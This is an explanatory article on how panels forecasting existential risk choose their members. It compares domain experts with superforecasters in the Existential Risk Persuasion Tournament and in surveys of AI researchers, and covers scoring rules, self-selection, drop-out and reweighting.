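# How forecasters are chosen for panels on existential risk and the long-term future

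## Why does it matter who is asked about existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate how often nuclear war, engineered pathogens or artificial intelligence (AI) would cause one, so researchers who want a probability have to ask people for estimates. They collect and combine forecasts from a group of people, called a panel, and usually report the median.

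The largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods, brought together 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-term geopolitical questions. The institute published the main results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* in July 2023. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

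"Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of all humans die within five years, and "extinction" means that the human population falls below 5,000. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the organisers spent about six months on definitions. Earlier researchers had used "AI risk" for everything from public annoyance to human extinction, which made forecasts hard to compare. The table below combines figures from that interview with figures from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute.

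| Outcome by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | about 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |

In each row for a single human cause, the expert figure comes from specialists in that cause. The last row covers events such as asteroid impacts and solar flares, and there the two groups agree. Karger took this as a sign that experts do not simply give higher numbers to everything. The groups' estimates are similar where the historical record supplies a base rate, and differ by a factor of about seven or eight where it does not. Participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pathogens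 and nuclear weapons. An organiser who recruits people because they worry about one of these dangers will therefore probably get higher numbers for the others as well.

### One number or two

A reader who wants a single probability must first decide whose forecasts to count, and how much that choice matters depends on how the probability will be used. Expected deaths differ by the same ratio as the forecasts. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. For a policy with a fixed target, the absolute level matters more than the ratio. A government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe under 5% has already met its target if the superforecasters are right, but must cut the risk by more than half if the experts are.

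The choice of forecasters has already changed the results of published research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) examines whether faster scientific progress still does more good than harm once the dangers of new technology are counted. It uses forecasts from the tournament, and its results differ greatly depending on which group's forecasts are used. Karger advises running such calculations with both groups' figures. If the conclusion holds at both 0.3% and 3%, the choice of panel hardly matters. Otherwise, the analyst should be unsure of the conclusion.

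Other sources widen the range further. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, uses the superforecasters' 0.38% for a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". It also gives the mean forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, which in March 2026 was 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. His figure for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters', though the figures are only roughly comparable because his definition is broader than the tournament's and his estimate runs to 2120.

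Combining the two groups' forecasts still requires a decision about how much weight each group gets. The arithmetic mean of the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1.7%, and the geometric mean is about 1.1%. Both give the two groups equal weight, which needs to be justified. Taking the median of all the individual forecasts would instead give each person equal weight, and the result would lean heavily towards the superforecasters, because 88 of them answered the question on AI extinction, compared with only 29 AI experts.

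The true risk may not lie between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Karger warned against assuming that it does, because researchers know very little about how well anyone forecasts very unlikely events. People may be poor at telling one in a thousand from one in a million, in which case both groups' estimates could be far too high. A survey of the general public that accompanied the tournament gives some reason for this worry, since estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when respondents were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, but had no data on how much weaker. Both groups' estimates could also be too low if each group left out the people who worry most.

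Discussion did not remove the problem. The participants spent four months exchanging arguments, with cash prizes for persuasive ones, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other.

### What the two titles certify

The term "superforecaster" comes from a contest funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Five university teams competed to find the best ways of drawing forecasts from crowds, on questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, for which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. At the end of each year, the project named the top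 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams of their own.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that experts disagreed when the project informally surveyed them about selecting top forecasters. Some expected those selected to slide back towards the average, reasoning that they had mostly been lucky. Others thought past performance was the best available guide to future performance. The superforecasters did in fact keep their accuracy from one year to the next. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since added to the group people with top records on its public website, Good Judgment Open.

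The title "superforecaster" marks a top score in one contest or on one site, and a strong forecaster on Metaculus does not hold it unless Good Judgment has also awarded it. The contest's questions covered events months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and Karger has pointed out that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A question about extinction by 2100 covers a much longer period, and its probability is far outside that range.

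Panel organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, which they judge from publications, citations or employment. The tournament's experts included people who publish on nuclear or biological risk and people who work on AI in industry. None of these credentials requires a scored forecast, so an AI researcher may have thought about the dangers of AI for ten years without ever writing down a probability that somebody later checked.

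### Scoring a forecast

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecasts on it. Short-run questions resolve within about three years, long-run questions after ten years or more. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

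Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who puts 90% on an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a long-run average above 0.25 has done worse than that. Some researchers add the squared gap between forecast and outcome for the event to the same gap for its opposite, which doubles every score, so readers have to check which version a paper uses before comparing numbers.

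The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The score that this forecaster expects is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the answer, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from answering 70% and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%. The honest answer scores better because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared. If the organisers scored the gap itself, the same person would expect 0.42 from an honest 70% and only 0.30 from a claim of certainty, so exaggerating would improve their score.

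The Brier score is proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts, but at very low probabilities it is bad at distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% about 0.00001. That difference would be negligible in an average that included even a few ordinary questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend a logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule is also proper, and it gives a score of minus infinity to anyone who calls an event impossible if the event then happens.

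A better rule cannot make up for the shortage of outcomes, though. The forecast of 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the forecast of 3% implies a 97% chance, so humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.03. Even in 2100, people would learn very little from that one question about which group had judged the risk better.

### The two links

Since nobody can score these panels on the questions that matter most, the case for any one of them has to rest on something measurable now. Organisers use a screen, meaning any rule or test that decides who is admitted: a past Brier score, a test of forecasting skill, a list of publications. A screen has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts the later performance for which the organisers chose it, and researchers usually express this as a correlation. For a panel on existential risk, the performance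 in question is accuracy about events decades away, and the argument for the screen normally reaches it by two links:

1. The screen predicts short-run accuracy.
2. Short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy.

Using a screening test to choose long-run forecasters relies on the test predicting short-run accuracy and on short-run accuracy predicting long-run accuracy, and weaknesses in the two links compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test has a correlation of 0.5 with short-run accuracy, which in turn has a correlation of 0.4 with long-run accuracy. If the relations are linear and the test is related to long-run accuracy only through short-run accuracy, its correlation with long-run accuracy is the product, 0.2. If the test is also related to long-run accuracy in other ways, that correlation could even be negative. And if short-run accuracy has no bearing on long-run accuracy,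 a high score on even an excellent test of short-run skill is no reason to trust someone's forecasts about 2100.

Superforecasters are selected for their past scores. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that those scores predicted short-run accuracy on the same sort of question two years in a row. Superforecasters' long-run accuracy is much less certain. Hadshar notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields like AI, to long-range questions, or to events unlike those in their record.

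For domain experts, the link between credentials and short-run accuracy looks weaker. For a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts struggled to beat simple statistical models, although they had little incentive to do their best.

One defence of expert panels does not depend on short-run accuracy. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, a forecasting record built on geopolitics in ordinary times may be a poor guide, and one may want to defer to the people who know the technology. On this view, knowledge of the subject bears directly on the long run, so an expert could misjudge next year's test results and still be right about the century. That may be so, but a weakness of the argument is that no score available today could disprove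 it.

Even if both links were established, we might still not know how large the risk is. The most accurate short-run forecasters would also have to differ noticeably from everyone else in their views on it, and so far they do not. After 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

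## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament choose its participants?

When they planned the tournament, the organisers had no evidence about who forecasts existential risks best. Karger and colleagues acknowledged this in their March 2022 design paper and named two disputes they wanted to resolve. The first is between researchers who want a panel with as many viewpoints as possible and those who want the most skilled forecasters they can find. The second is between people who trust established experts and people who trust generalists with good forecasting records.

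The authors guessed that superforecasters would predict more accurately than specialists, and that specialists would be better at identifying which early events would signal a coming disaster. They also expected specialists to raise more false alarms about events that fit their own theories. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat teams made up of only one group.

To find out whether forecasting skill or subject knowledge matters more, the paper proposed comparing two types of team. Organisers would form the first by choosing the best forecasters among people who know the subject well enough, and the second by choosing the most knowledgeable among people who forecast well enough. In the simpler 2022 tournament, the organisers chose superforecasters for their forecasting record and experts for their credentials. Their account of the selection mentions no minimum standard of knowledge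 for the superforecasters or of forecasting skill for the experts. The two groups therefore differed in at least two ways, so a disagreement between their forecasts does not by itself show whether knowledge or forecasting skill explains it.

### The call for experts

Recruitment began with a short web form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which used an early name for the project. Philip Tetlock's research team used the form to collect email addresses from anyone who might want to take part, and promised a longer survey within a couple of weeks. The team explained that participants would forecast on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war, over periods from under three years to thirty years or more, and would compete on both accuracy and the persuasiveness of their reasons.

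The organisers then published a fuller call, with a deadline of 13 May. They wanted people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They encouraged people who were unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway. Ten people who completed the application survey would win $2,000 each, and applicants who did better on some of its forecasting questions had a higher chance of winning. The organisers therefore had some information about how well applicants could forecast, but nothing in their description of how they picked experts suggests that they used it.

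The organisers also wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and academic and corporate research laboratories, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. Some experts came through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard existential risk as one of the world's most important problems. The call for participants included endorsements from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on such risks. Their names probably attracted people who already took the subject seriously, but meant little to most nuclear strategists or virologists.

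Hundreds of people replied. Two analysts, working independently, sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and where the two disagreed, a third person settled the matter after a group discussion. The organisers then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise and ended up with 80:

- 32 experts on AI
- 15 "general" experts, who study long-run risks to humanity as a whole
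- 12 experts on biological risk
- 12 experts on nuclear risk
- 9 experts on climate change

The same analysts decided each person's field. These judgements were not always clear-cut. Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 14 experts on biological risk, but the organisers' working paper reports 12.

The tournament's experts varied widely in seniority. The AI group included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Of the 14 biological experts in Williams's count, eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor (a few had more than one role). Six of the 14 worked on health security, two on technology policy, two on forecasting infectious disease, and only one each on synthetic biology and bioengineering. Most of the "biorisk experts" in the results were therefore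 not senior virologists. The organisers have kept participants' employers confidential, so outsiders cannot examine the selection much more closely.

### The superforecasters

The organisers found the 89 superforecasters with the help of the company Good Judgment. According to Williams, each had either held the title in the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or finished near the top of a later short-run tournament run by the company. (Hadshar's write-up of the AI forecasts has 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which is the wrong way round.)

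Some participants doubted that the screening had worked. One wrote afterwards that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster, though they were not one, and another thought the selection had not been very strict. By Williams's account, the first case should not have happened, and the participant was not sure that it had. McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, later described a fellow participant as "more competent and diligent than most superforecasters" in the tournament. That comment supported a funding application, so it is only weak evidence about the other participants.

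One participant complained that forecasters had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Software could have caught this mistake as people typed it in. Someone else in that participant's group predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. These are the recollections of a handful of the 169 participants, and at least one other remembered good discussions in the later stages. A few absurd answers also barely affect a median. But they do show a weakness in screening on past scores, because somebody who forecast carefully in an earlier contest, with quick feedback and a ranking to climb, may not take the same care over a question about 2100.

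### The work and the pay

Participants first made forecasts alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. They then joined teams and compared forecasts. For each question, the team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022.

The organisers advertised pay of between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how much participants did and how accurate they were. Because they could not wait until 2100 to score the long-run questions, they rewarded participants on those questions for predicting other forecasters' answers. Someone who did the minimum of three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and received the lowest payment would have earned roughly $42 to $56 an hour. That might attract a graduate student but probably not a senior researcher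 at an AI company, which may be one reason why students made up so much of the biological group.

The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of them. Participants had to answer only three of the 14 questions about biological risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people gave early answers to the 45 shorter-run questions to measure whether the two groups' views converged on them, and called this a flaw of the project. Optional questions add another round of selection, since people who choose to answer a question about bioweapons programmes, for example, may differ from those who skip it.

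The organisers asked about pathogens that could kill most of humanity only in surveys before and after the main tournament, so participants did not debate those questions. The organisers worried that written arguments about how a pathogen could kill so many people might help somebody to make one.

### What the organisers did not test

The tournament did not require experts to show skill at forecasting, or superforecasters to show knowledge of AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons.

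About 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters reported spending more than 200 hours, or five working weeks, in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. If everyone answered, about ten superforecasters had spent more time on these causes than over half of the experts had. A researcher can know a great deal about machine learning without working on its dangers, but the titles "expert" and "superforecaster" still separate people by knowledge of existential risk less cleanly than they appear to.

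The experts' knowledge was also narrow. A specialist in nuclear weapons is a domain expert on nuclear war but more or less an outsider on AI. If all 80 experts had answered a question about nuclear war, 68 of them would have been from other fields, and the pooled median would mostly have reflected their views. The working paper therefore reports results on each question separately for specialists in that topic and for experts in other fields.

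Separate results also make it easier to see how knowing about AI affects forecasts about it. The climate and nuclear experts came through the same channels as the AI experts and agreed to the same months of work for the same pay, so comparing the two groups' forecasts about AI removes some of the effect of who volunteered. Some of that effect remains, since an organisation that works on existential risk may have sent people in several fields who already shared a view of AI.

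### Who volunteered

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 80 | 89 |
| Had attended an effective altruism meetup | about 42% | about 9% |
| Over 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year | 44% | 11% |
| Dropped out | 51% | 19% |
| Finished (calculated from the rows above) | about 39 | about 72 |

The first two percentages in the table are self-reported. The difference in meetup attendance is large, so the experts' higher estimates could reflect either their knowledge or their social circles.

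To see how much attendance could matter, suppose that it is the only difference between the two groups, so that experts and superforecasters who have been to a meetup think alike, and so do those who have not. In the most extreme case, every attendee gives a higher figure than every non-attendee. Non-attendees then make up the bottom 58% of the experts, so the expert median falls at the 86th percentile of non-attendees (50 divided by 58). They make up the bottom 91% of the superforecasters, whose median falls at only the 55th percentile of non-attendees (50 divided by 91).

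Whether that is a big difference depends on how widely the forecasts are spread. For extinction caused by AI, they were spread very widely. Half the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, and one participant gave 22%. In the extreme case, attendance alone could produce much or perhaps all of the gap between the two medians. The true effect is presumably smaller, and the 42% covers experts in all fields, so the figure for AI experts may be different. Separate medians for those who had and hadn't attended would nearly settle the question.

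Even those would need careful interpretation, though. Some people worry about extinction because their friends in effective altruism do. Others studied the arguments, were convinced, and then went to a meetup to find people who agreed. Adjusting the expert median for attendance would correct for the influence of friends on the first group, but it would also discard the considered judgement of the second.

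The organisers warned in an appendix to the working paper that the people who signed up do not represent the experts in each field. When a reader asked under Williams's post whether the biological experts might be more worried than most of their colleagues, the organisers replied that they thought so too, because several of their recruitment channels were close to effective altruism or directly concerned with existential risk. They expected these experts to be more concerned than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. They then added warnings to the post.

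They also said they did not know what a sampling frame for biological risk would look like. A sampling frame is the list of people from which a panel draws its invitations. A public call on blogs and Twitter has no such list, so nobody can say what share of the people who saw the call responded, or compare those who applied with those who ignored it. Without a list of the whole field, analysts also cannot reweight the answers by counting some respondents more than others so that the panel resembles the field.

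### Who stayed

The drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters fit the organisers' other published figures. At those rates, about 41 of the 80 experts and 17 of the 89 superforecasters left. That is 58 of 169 people, or 34%, which matches the overall rate in the working paper. Williams's survey figures are similar. Fourteen biological experts completed the first survey and seven completed the last, while the number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73.

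Experts were 47% of the people who started the tournament and about 35% of those who finished. This drop matters less for the best-known results, because they can include answers from people who left. For example, the median for extinction caused by AI comes from 88 superforecasters, more than the number who finished, so some of them must have left early. Those who left had discussed their answers less.

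The loss was more serious for biological risk. The experts' estimate of about 1% for extinction by a pathogen comes from the final survey, so it is based on seven people. Williams checked whether the departures explained the changes between the first and last surveys, and found the same changes among participants who had completed both, so the changes were not only due to one sort of person leaving. The check cannot show what the missing experts would have thought by October.

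The Unjournal (2024), which organises public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the working paper. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written and unverified comparison of the evaluations with later versions of the paper, the evaluators asked whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether the authors had accounted enough for bias from drop-out. The same comparison found no formal analysis of that bias in the 2025 journal article. The organisers could do a simple analysis without new data, by using early forecasts to check whether people who later left had started out more or less worried than those who stayed.

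Participants gave mostly mundane reasons for leaving or losing interest. One did less than planned because the work took so much effort and the motivation wore off. Another recalled that everyone had been participating for months by the time experts and superforecasters started to exchange arguments, and that they were no longer required to post, as they had been in the first team stage. A superforecaster thought that the persuasion stages had lasted nearly three months and that a couple of weeks would have achieved most of the benefit. One participant who found the tournament a drag at times but stayed to the end cited a promise to do so, a belief in the value of forecasting, and the money.

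Neither side persuaded the other, but many of the experts who were supposed to do the persuading had left or stopped trying. The tournament was therefore a weaker test of whether argument can close the gap between the two sides than its length suggests.

### Were the experts unusually open to strange ideas?

One reader of the results proposed that the gap between superforecasters and experts came more from personality than from knowledge. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is an odd choice for a biologist or a machine-learning researcher. Experts who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas in general, and therefore readier to believe that AI could kill everyone this century. The reader took the experts' high drop-out rate as a sign that many had second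 thoughts about joining.

The drop-out rate is poor evidence for this. Experts may have left because they had demanding jobs, or because they enjoyed forecasting less than people who do it as a hobby. And if the less open experts were the ones who quit, their answers would still be in the main AI median.

A better test is to see where the two groups disagree. People who are open to strange ideas should give higher probabilities for many kinds of unlikely event, yet the two groups agreed on causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts. Karger and colleagues also report in their journal article that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Openness to strange ideas should have affected both, although facts and recent trends leave less room for it on questions about the next two years.

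The forecasts about AI's progress are harder to interpret. The groups were fairly close on what AI would be able to do. The AI experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed much more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The experts put the probability at 25%, and the superforecasters at 2% to 3%. Such growth would be unprecedented, so an unusually open person might well find it easier to believe in, but so might someone who understood the technology better. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the forecasts.

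The reader suggested that one way to test the objection would be for the organisers to give all participants a standard personality test. If the objection is right, the experts should score higher on openness than the superforecasters, and the people most worried about AI should score higher than the sceptics. That result would show that personality and forecasts are correlated, but not whose forecasts are better, because open-minded people may be quicker to accept strange claims, whether true or false.

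The reader's other proposal, that the organisers recruit academics and doctoral students from unrelated fields into the same tournament, would be more informative. Like the experts, these recruits would have agreed to an odd and time-consuming project, but they would have no special knowledge of existential risk. If their forecasts ended up near the experts', that would suggest that much of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from the sort of person who volunteers. The experts' knowledge, or the worry that drew them to the subject, would be the likelier cause if the recruits ended up near the superforecasters.

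Neither proposal would cover the people who never applied. To include them, the organisers would have to return to the laboratories and departments they had contacted and ask a sample of staff for a few probabilities, paying them for ten minutes of work rather than four months. Colleagues who do the same work but would never join a tournament are the best available comparison. If they gave much lower figures than the 32 AI experts who did join, the tournament's expert median would be too high as a summary of what AI researchers believe, whatever the true risk is.

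## How have other panels on AI risk chosen their experts?

The research group AI Impacts has tried to find out what AI researchers in general believe by writing to thousands of published authors, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put out an open call. Since the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has used two other methods. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, it invited people whom a government might consult about AI. For a smaller study in 2023, it chose people because of what they already believed about the danger from AI.

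### Writing to everyone who has published

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from October 2023. Its sampling frame was everyone who had recently published at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part, or 15% by the team's count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still described it as the most recent large survey of experts. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

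The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

Since 85% of the researchers did not answer, the results could easily be affected by nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who accept an invitation hold different views from people who don't. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 42% answered less. The median for all the researchers would fall below 5% if just over 51% of those who did not answer would have given a figure below 5%. So a difference of nine or ten percentage points between the two groups would be enough to lower the median, though perhaps only to 3% or 4%.

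AI Impacts took several precautions against response bias. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only three pages, the last of which mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Few researchers therefore left because the survey asked about extinction.

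The team also looked up details of many nonrespondents. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the sampling frame. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. Those who responded gave higher estimates of extinction risk than other respondents, so the overall estimate would probably have been higher if more of this group had taken part.

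A more direct check was to look only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, but it should have been lower if worried researchers had pushed up the overall result by responding more often.

This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence about researchers who ignore the survey invitation because they think the subject is silly. The median can also hide differences between groups, because many people give round numbers. According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile of the answers was also 5%, so one group could be noticeably less worried than another and still have the same median.

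After their survey of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) picked 28 nonrespondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, of whom one expected human-level AI later than the median of their group but earlier than the mean, and the other two expected it earlier than both. These answers gave no sign that nonrespondents were more sceptical, but 25 people still had not answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, had refused on principle, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. More reminders are unlikely to persuade people who object to the questions themselves.

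Even if everyone responded, the survey would only measure what published researchers say when asked, and their answers depend heavily on the question's wording. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. An earlier survey, which Grace and colleagues cite, drew its sampling frame from two of the same conferences, and its respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

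A sampling frame is still far better than an open invitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper on an audience at Harvard University, used a version of the survey's question on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording had changed slightly, the audience chose from bands instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the survey. But those differences probably don't explain a tenfold gap, and the paper lists the audience's self-selection among the likely causes.

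Open online surveys have a similar problem. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey gave a median forecast of 2030 for the arrival of AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described these participants roughly as junior AI professionals who think such systems might have horrible consequences. Their forecasts may be good, but this group does not represent the field.

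Some surveys combine a sampling frame with personal contacts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the researcher emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. About 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that one programme, so differences between them and the other respondents may reflect the programme more than safety research.

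### Inviting prominent people

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, wanted the views of the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They looked for them in four communities:

- **Computer scientists.** The team invited the most-cited authors in AI, a separate group of highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR since 2021.
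- **Economists.** The team invited highly cited authors on technology and growth, and past and present members of the US Economic Experts Panel. It later added people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI.
- **Industry professionals.** These were contributors to leading language models, and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- **Policy professionals.** The team listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picked up to five research staff at random from each.

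The team also sorted the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI into the four communities. It asked each invitee to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which added another 172 invitees. To qualify, people recommended this way had to meet the criteria for one of the other groups or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). This requirement removed only seven of those who had enrolled.

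Too few people accepted at first, so the team extended its lists. The totals and percentages in the table below are calculated from the team's counts.

| Community | Initial frame | Full frame | Took part | Share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
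| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel consisted of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the 59 missing from the table presumably came through referrals. By current job, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 people in industry and 119 in policy.

The panel's participation rate of 7% is about half that of the survey of AI authors, but participating takes much more time. Members answer a survey roughly every month for at least three years, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three, compared with about 15 minutes for the survey of AI authors. Experts on the panel receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The number of people completing each survey fell by 23% from the first to the second and by 4% from the second to the third.

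The superforecasters were much easier to recruit. The team invited 67 through the company Good Judgment, and 60 took part, whereas only about one in fourteen people on the long list of experts did. Nonresponse could therefore have distorted the experts' answers a great deal but the superforecasters' very little. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as the median expert, for half the basic pay.

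The panel's results show what prominent people expect, which is useful to a minister who wants to know whether one adviser's opinion is unusual. They do not show what the typical AI researcher expects, and there is no natural list of "people worth consulting" to check them against. The organisers also chose to give each community a quarter of the total weight, but this made little difference on the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of communities on every suitable question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

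Low participation from industry is a more serious weakness, especially if Karger is right that people at the frontier may understand AI best. Just 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### Reweighting the answers

The people who joined the panel differed from those on the initial list in two ways that might affect their forecasts. About 14% of the people on the list had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of the panel. The definition of a tie was deliberately broad, and included anyone whose employer had received funding linked to effective altruism or whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but only 8% of the panel.

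Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the answers to match the initial list. To see how this works, suppose that respondents with ties to effective altruism give an average probability of 10% for some event, and the others give 4%. (These two answers are invented, but the shares are the panel's.)

| | Share of respondents | Share of initial list | Weight | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
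| Ties to effective altruism | 28% | 14% | 14 ÷ 28 = 0.50 | 10% |
| No ties | 72% | 86% | 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19 | 4% |

Without weights, the panel's average is 0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 4%, or about 5.7%. With weights, it is 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 4%, or about 4.8%. The change equals the excess share of people with ties, 14 percentage points, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' answers. It is less than one percentage point here, even though one group's answer is two and a half times the other's.

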